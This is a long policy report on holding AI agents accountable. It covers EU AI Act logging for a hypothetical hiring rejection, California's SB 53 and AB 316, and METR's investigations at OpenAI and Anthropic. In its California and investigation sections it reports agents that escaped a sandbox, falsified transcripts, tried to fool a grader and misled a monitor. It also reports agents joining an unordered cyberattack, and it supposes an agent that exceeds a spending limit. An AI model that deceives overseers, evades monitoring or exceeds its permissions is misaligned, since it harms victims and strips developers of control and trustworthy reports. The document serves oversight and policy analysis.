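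These powers make the AI Office a forum in Bovens's sense. A company that refuses to comply with an order faces a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

### A rejection involving three agents

Suppose that in March 2028 Marta applies to manage a warehouse for a Dutch logistics company. The company uses a recruitment agent that a software vendor began selling that January. The agent sends her CV to a second company's agent, which checks her work history and reports a two-year gap. Marta was on parental leave during the gap, but a third company's agent deducts five points for it and scores her skills at 58 out of 100. The recruitment agent's cut-off is 60, so it puts Marta on a list of forty rejections, and an employee in human resources approves the whole list with one click.

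Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications, and the employee's click does not exempt this one. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. When an agent coordinates other agents towards a high-risk decision, the draft guidelines also treat them all as one system, so the vendor cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among three agents.

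The Act does not list what a recruitment system must log, but logs that serve the purposes in Article 12 would have to show at least which agents took part, what they exchanged, and how the score led to the rejection.

| Record | Who would probably hold it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The application, the rejection and the employee's approval | The employer | The authorities, and Marta as far as it contains her personal data |
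| Messages between the agents, the score and the cut-off | The vendor, perhaps with a copy at the employer | The authorities, and the employer if the vendor shares it |
| How the second agent found the gap and the third calculated the score | The companies running those agents | The vendor if its contracts provide for it, and authorities that obtain it from those companies |

Marta has no right under the Act to see the logs. The employer must tell her that it used a high-risk system, and the European Commission's *Article 86* then entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A good explanation would cover the score, the cut-off and the five points she lost for the gap. But her claim is against the employer, which can explain the five points only if the third company has told the vendor about them and the vendor has told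 the employer.

Data protection law already lets applicants ask for a copy of their personal data, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the new right also covers decisions that involve a person, such as the employee who approved Marta's rejection.

How long the companies keep their logs may be a bigger problem for her. If the employer rejects her on 1 March, the six-month minimum for keeping the logs ends on 1 September. If she begins to suspect discrimination in October, after meeting other rejected parents, the companies may already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless the system's purpose required keeping them longer. An equality body could ask the market surveillance authority to obtain documents for it, but neither can recover deleted logs.

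If the vendor discovers that its system penalises parental leave, it may have to report a serious incident, because the system may be breaking anti-discrimination law. It would have 15 days to do so, or two days if the problem amounted to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. The report would go to a regulator, and Article 73 does not require anyone to tell Marta.

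### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people in Marta's position get compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed a link between a company's fault and the system's output, so the injured person would not have had to prove one. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

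A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the directive treats software, including AI, as a product for which a manufacturer can be liable without fault. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed job. Marta would have to rely on national discrimination law or on data protection law, and her case could depend on logs that other companies hold.

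### Whether the Act already covers agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls the Commission's thinking on regulating them "only preliminary". The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for organisations that certify AI systems, under "other emerging AI technologies".

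Good arguments support this approach. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents, and the high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. Marta's rejection has the same effect on her whether one model produced it or three agents did. A special category would also lead to disputes about what counts as an agent, a term that the Commission says people use inconsistently. These arguments are strong for an agent that a company sells for recruitment, but weaker for a general office agent that someone asks to shortlist candidates.

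The European Commission's draft guidelines are meant to prevent providers of general-purpose agents from avoiding responsibility. They treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk and warns that the conditions for avoiding it may be hard to meet.

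A provider that does meet them can pass its duties to its customer. If the logistics company uses an office agent for recruitment after the provider has clearly excluded that use, the company changes the agent's intended purpose and legally becomes its provider. It then has to supply the technical documentation, ensure proper logging and report incidents. The original provider would normally have to give it information and technical access, but under the Omnibus it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

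The employer would then owe an account that it could not give, which is one of the two failures of accountability that Lechterman describes. If its managers decided to automate hiring, it is fair to say that they should have bought a recruitment product instead. But an employee can paste forty CVs into an office agent in a few minutes, without anyone realising that the company has become the provider of a high-risk system.

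The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a software company, the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Several companies in one chain

In Marta's case, Article 25 requires the vendor to have a written agreement with the companies that supply the other two agents. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

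The rule works if the vendor chooses its suppliers in advance, but an agent might find and use a scoring service that the vendor has never heard of while it is working. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a new scoring service counts as such a change, the vendor might need a new assessment every week; otherwise, the original assessment may no longer describe the system in use.

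A vendor could avoid the problem by restricting its agent to approved services, which would make the agent less flexible but much easier to investigate. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

Jenkins and colleagues, who report on a workshop of thirty experts in March 2026, think the main difficulty is that the law assigns duties to fixed roles. In practice, one company may control an agent's instructions, another its memory and a third its tools. They call for a way to map each workflow that shows who controls each decision, what evidence would be needed after an incident, and when the duty to intervene passes from one party to another. In Marta's case, the third company might then be responsible for the deduction,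 and the vendor for checking it before setting a cut-off.

### Records of actions without reasons

Even complete logs may not explain a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that companies usually log technical events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. Many serious failures arise outside these events, for example when it is unclear who delegated what to whom or whether a reviewer really exercised oversight. The paper argues that ordinary event logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI do high-risk work together.

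The log in Marta's case might record that an employee approved forty rejections at 11:42. To judge the approval, an investigator would also need to know whether the screen showed the gap in her work history, whether the employee could open her CV, and what would have happened if the employee had objected.

Storing the agents' chains of thought would add some reasons to the logs, but Article 12 does not expressly require it. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that explanations help an overseer only if they are faithful to what the system did. In Marta's case, if the score rose to 63 when the scoring agent was rerun without the gap, that would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote. To rerun it, an investigator would need the exact version of the agent and its inputs, not just a list of events.

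### Full logs and privacy

The records that would best explain Marta's rejection also contain a lot of private information. An employer that advertises 50 jobs a year and receives 200 applications for each would collect logs on 10,000 people, almost all of whom it would never hire. The logs could reveal illnesses, family circumstances and past dismissals, along with whatever the agents inferred from them. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

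Jenkins and colleagues call this a traceability paradox because the logs that make a system accountable can also become surveillance. They suggest storing records in layers with different access rules, using cryptographic checks to reveal tampering, and keeping evidence for regulators longer than routine data. The employer's managers might see only times, scores and the names of the agents involved. The CVs and the agents' messages would stay sealed unless an applicant complained or an authority asked for them.

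This would reduce the number of people who can read about Marta's family life, but somebody would still have to store the details. Without them, a log would show a score of 58 and a cut-off of 60, but not that parental leave had made the difference. A cryptographic check can show that nobody has altered a record, but it cannot restore one that a company has deleted. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, are planning joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. Employers will need the guidelines before December 2027, because they have to decide how long to keep each layer before they know which applicants will complain.

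## California's rules on incidents, whistleblowers and blaming the AI

Two California laws began to apply on 1 January 2026, when most of the European Union's duties had yet to take effect. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own. Both laws cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. In an early test of SB 53, the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

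### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The strictest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments. Every three months, it normally also sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

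The law mostly lets the company decide what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check them. One drawback is that companies that promise little have few commitments they could break. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

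### Which incidents a developer must report

A "critical safety incident" is any of these four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or dies.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

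A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The attack on Hugging Face involved these kinds of conduct, but its harm was far below the thresholds.

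Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, and its conditions exclude many deceptions. It would not cover the invoice agent, which lied to its operator rather than its developer. It also would not cover a coding agent that falsely told its developer it had fixed a bug, unless the lie was a way around the developer's controls or monitoring. The exception for tests excludes experiments like the one with the simulated trader. That exception is sensible because developers would have a reason to run fewer tests if they had to report every deception they deliberately provoked.

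A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California has no equivalent of the European code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The report only has to give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

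The attorney general enforces these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether the 2026 incidents qualified

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the attack met each condition of the deception clause. They concluded that it might meet some of them, but that it was far from clear it met them all. Outside investigators later published evidence from the agents' transcripts that strengthened the case for deception, and the table adds this evidence to Arnold and Llerena's analysis.

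| Condition | Reasons to think the attack met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts | The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning |
| An aim of subverting controls or monitoring | Agents escaped the sandbox and tried to fool the grader | Scoring a test may not count as monitoring, and OpenAI said its monitors' logs were unaffected |
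| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking of assigned targets, not deception | OpenAI had removed safeguards so that the models would hack as well as they could |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | Nobody was injured and the damage was limited |

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services took a similar view, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That reading of the law is defensible, but the hearing took place more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so the office may have known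 little about what the agents had done.

The definition's main weakness is that a company only has to report after establishing deception and increased catastrophic risk, although the state needs information from the company to judge either. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and failures of safety measures, even when nobody has been hurt. They would also allow longer deadlines for less urgent cases and give officials power to ask for details.

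Anthropic's four intrusions fit the clause even less well, because the company found no attempt at concealment. Mythos 5's reasoning did mislead a monitor, but a model that reasons its way to a false belief may not be using a "deceptive technique". Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta either.

Nothing public shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report anyway. The law exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act. The emergency office must publish yearly summaries, but only from January 2027 and with the companies' names removed. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

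Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to make the law stronger.

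### Protection for employees

Employees sometimes know about an incident before the state does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a danger and from making them sign contracts that prevent disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

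Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had seen the security alert on 27 June and wanted to tell the attorney general that agents were moving through the network. The new whistleblower rules would probably cover a member of the safety team but might not cover an engineer who only maintained servers. Even the safety team member would need reason to fear a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and unauthorised hacking is a crime. The older law might therefore protect the engineer better once the agents had broken into someone else's systems.

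SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, which may matter given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

### What California has enforced

The public record shows no penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first accusation, in February, concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it and said the relevant wording in its safety framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

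California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. One likely reason for using the older laws is that they do not require the state to prove a catastrophic risk.

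The attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the total is right, a broader duty to report losses of control would have produced about 80 reports from OpenAI's testing. A small office could read that many, so the risk of overwhelming the state is a weak reason to keep the definition so narrow.

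The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum with the power to demand an account and is asking a court to help get one.

The state is seeking fines of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each customer who saw one. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models. Those orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

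### New York and the federal government

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents the same way California does, so they would probably exclude the same attack. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but this is an improvement only for incidents that meet the definition.

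Congress has considered overriding such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local reviewed SB 53 after the summer's attacks. California's November lawsuit proceeds under state law. SB 53 lets the emergency office accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

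### What AB 316 removes and leaves

SB 53 sets out developers' duties to the state, while AB 316 applies when someone harmed by an AI system sues. AB 316 added California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts traces the reasoning to a 1979 IBM maxim that computers cannot be held accountable, so the people who build or use them must be. Medsker and Virmani make much the same objection to blaming a system's autonomy.

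AB 316 removes an excuse but does not make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a case, often by showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. The defendant can still contest three matters:

- **Causation:** something other than the AI system caused the harm.
- **Foreseeability:** a reasonable company could not have expected such harm.
- **Comparative fault:** someone else, perhaps the plaintiff, shares the blame.

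The second of these is close to the forbidden argument. A developer cannot say "the agent did it by itself", but it can say "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do it". That defense depends on what the developer knew, which a court can investigate. The California attorney general calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", and the warning signs in OpenAI's timeline, which go back to May, support that claim. A developer facing the first incident of its kind would have a better argument, but after the publicity of 2026 few developers could call an escape from a sandbox unforeseeable.

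### An unauthorised purchase

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the firm's office agent to buy a printer for no more than $400. The agent finds nothing suitable and orders a $4,000 machine that the shop refuses to take back.

The shop would sue the firm for the price. Under California's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a program can form a contract for the person using it even if no human reviewed the deal, so the firm can't avoid paying just because nobody there saw the order. The firm has a better argument if the shop had reason to know about the limit, for example because the agent's signed permission stated $400. If the shop saw only a valid company card and an ordinary order, the firm would probably have to pay.

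The firm could then sue the developer for its loss. AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the model's autonomy, but not from arguing that the firm was careless to give an agent a card with no spending limit. The firm would also face two larger obstacles outside AB 316. The developer's terms of service may limit its liability, and California courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship. So the firm might lose even if everyone agreed the model had ignored a clear instruction.

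If the agent had instead paid with a card number it found online, the cardholder would have no contract with the firm or the developer and so would not be bound by either company's terms. But the cardholder would first have to find out whose agent had made the purchase.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the Australian proposal

Courts can reject the excuse without a special law. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrote that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

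In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

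The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and knew from the start whom to sue. Still, the decision suggests that the defence that AB 316 bans was already weak. The law's practical benefit may be to save plaintiffs the cost of defeating that defence.

Australia is considering a broader rule after an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to its healthcare system in June 2026. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the public did not learn of the breach until September. In November, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended that people or companies be held accountable for what agents do, one of more than 40 recommendations in its final report, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. EconoTimes'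 *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a separate government review proposed a duty to report misaligned behaviour and possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

Depending on the legislation, the committee's principle could go further than AB 316, which removes one defence and leaves the rest of the law unchanged. Australia would have the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues favour if companies had to pay regardless of care, but the result might be close to California's if they could still avoid paying by showing that they had taken reasonable care.

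### Liability as a deterrent

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company more careful only if the expected cost exceeds what carelessness saves, the same condition as for any other penalty. Let i be the probability that a victim can identify the defendant, q the probability of then proving the case, s the share of the award that the defendant can pay, and L the award itself. Then

expected payment = i × q × s × L.

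Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage and a court would award that amount. If the victim has a 50% chance of finding the operator and a 40% chance of then proving the case, and the operator could pay half the award, the expected payment is $100,000. An operator interested only in money would spend no more than $100,000 to prevent the $1 million of damage. The expected payment may be even lower, because some victims never sue.

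AB 316 mainly improves a victim's chance of proving a case. It would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, who did not know whom to sue. Hugging Face could identify a defendant only because OpenAI contacted it. Liability can discourage this kind of disclosure, because a company that admits its agent was responsible raises the probability that it is identified, i, from near zero to one. A duty to report would counter that incentive, but SB 53 covers few incidents and does not require anyone to share the reports with victims.

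Plaintiffs will find it hard to prove their case when the defendant holds the transcripts. They can usually demand documents once a lawsuit begins, but they need enough evidence to start one and enough money to continue it. If the attorney general's complaint is accurate, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to get detailed records from OpenAI. A volunteer programmer would find it much harder. A court might be able to penalise a company for destroying evidence, but not for failing to create logs that no law required.

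Even a defendant who is found liable may be unable to pay. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face, but a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars has no more to lose from causing $10 million of damage than from causing $10,000. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. California's rules on shared fault reduce the problem when a richer company is also to blame, because each defendant in a negligence case can be liable for all of the victim's economic losses. If a jury found a bankrupt operator 90% at fault and the developer 10%, the victim could recover all of those losses from the developer. This gives developers a reason to care who uses their agents and with what permissions, but the rule applies only if a court finds them at fault too.

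Compulsory insurance could also cover damages that operators can't pay, as it does for drivers. Insurers might charge less for an agent with spending limits and reliable logs, so careful operators would save money before anything went wrong. However, a state can enforce car insurance because it registers cars and the police can stop them. There is no comparable register of agents, and the operators most likely to skip the insurance would be the hardest for victims to find.

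## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

California has accused OpenAI of withholding records from state investigators. Months earlier, OpenAI had let three outside researchers study more than a thousand transcripts from its agents, and Anthropic has since given outsiders longer and wider access. The companies invited all of these outsiders and kept some control over what they could publish.

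A developer that investigates its own agents may prefer the explanation with the easiest fix. In July, Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions mainly to an operational failure, and it corrected this itself six weeks later. If it hadn't, nobody outside the company would have had the transcripts needed to do so.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR proposed a procedure for such cases on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log every serious case of an agent defying its developer or user and to investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents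 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents tried to hide what they had done.

Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

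Investigators cannot answer all of these questions from transcripts alone. To find out whether an agent would have done something worse, they need to run the model themselves in similar situations. To look for causes in training, they need to search the training records, for example by having a language model check each one for attempts to leave a sandbox. METR also asks for complete transcripts and interviews with staff. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a version of the model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The retraining makes these tests expensive.

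METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was one of the narrower kind. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, beginning on the evening of 29 July, but invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August.

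OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the attack and its planned fixes, so the investigation left out most of what METR wanted to know about causes.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. After the first, Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI a private report in which they questioned how it had compiled the data it gave them. In a second report they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. Until then, the researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, meant a phase of some joint project. It was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the others'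 work, so a report based only on the first visit might have missed one of the main organisers.

The researchers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack. They also had too little time to read the records without using Sol. To read all 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 70 a day.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the researchers paraphrased some of those left out. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers corrected errors and changed the emphasis and tone in places. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

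METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that the inquiry was not independent because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could edit the result. OpenAI will also decide whether the same people may investigate its next incident, and it gained good publicity from inviting them.

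Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their claims and conclusions, but readers cannot tell what the report would have contained without that pressure.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case about METR's work at Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to give up an audit after living with or dating someone at the company. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

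The last objection is hard to answer, because no law obliges either company to let METR in. Money is probably a smaller problem. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could have paid for $400,000 of computing itself, though not for access to OpenAI's offices.

METR has not always wanted the role others give it. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

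Wijk and colleagues nonetheless think their investigation set an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions during a busy period and gave them more data when they complained about what they had. The company's editing rights did not prevent every inconvenient result, since they also published their finding that agents had altered some of the transcripts, which does not fit easily with OpenAI's own account.

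Their report is therefore good evidence on the seven questions, and far better than OpenAI's version alone. It does not clear OpenAI on matters it left out, such as the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with more generous terms for METR to investigate its four intrusions. METR could see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

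Collecting transcripts for METR led Anthropic's staff to discover the January intrusion before the investigation had properly begun. The eight weeks that began on 9 September ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed in September that every leading AI company should permanently host outside evaluators with "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team this access. Anthropic said it wanted to answer publicly for its decisions but could not publish all the information behind them, because some of it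 was commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. Evaluators could see that information and report their conclusions.

Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the METR employees' conclusions but can require some redactions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has been a victim itself and knows what victims need from an investigation.

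Six people are very few at a company that recently had to search 481 million transcripts. They will have to choose a small number of questions and rely on Anthropic's own tools to find the relevant records. Their months-long stay is still a big improvement on six days, because it gives them time to learn which records exist and ask for them by name.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, rather than an incident. That speed matters for safety because models that improve faster leave less time to find their faults. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked there for just over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen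 people and reviewed internal data. That is around 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers at OpenAI. METR again took no fee but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

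METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It used both protections and added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR was also able to publish its main conclusions freely.

These protections are worth having. Suppose an evaluator finds ten confidential facts, six alarming and four reassuring, and the company removes the six alarming ones. Without any protection, the published report would look reassuring. If the evaluator can still publish its conclusion and say that facts were removed, readers at least know that the evidence they see is incomplete. But they have to trust the evaluator's judgement about the removed facts. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

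Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety rules. She argues that outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. AI companies rarely share details with rivals in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public reports. Scientists outside the industry, who do not profit from faster development, can join the debate only if they see the evidence. Publication also helps people spot an evaluator that is incompetent or too friendly to the company.

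Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, even though the researchers did not publish their prompts or code. METR had much less access at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but it could show readers more of what it found. At Anthropic, its staff learned far more than they could publish.

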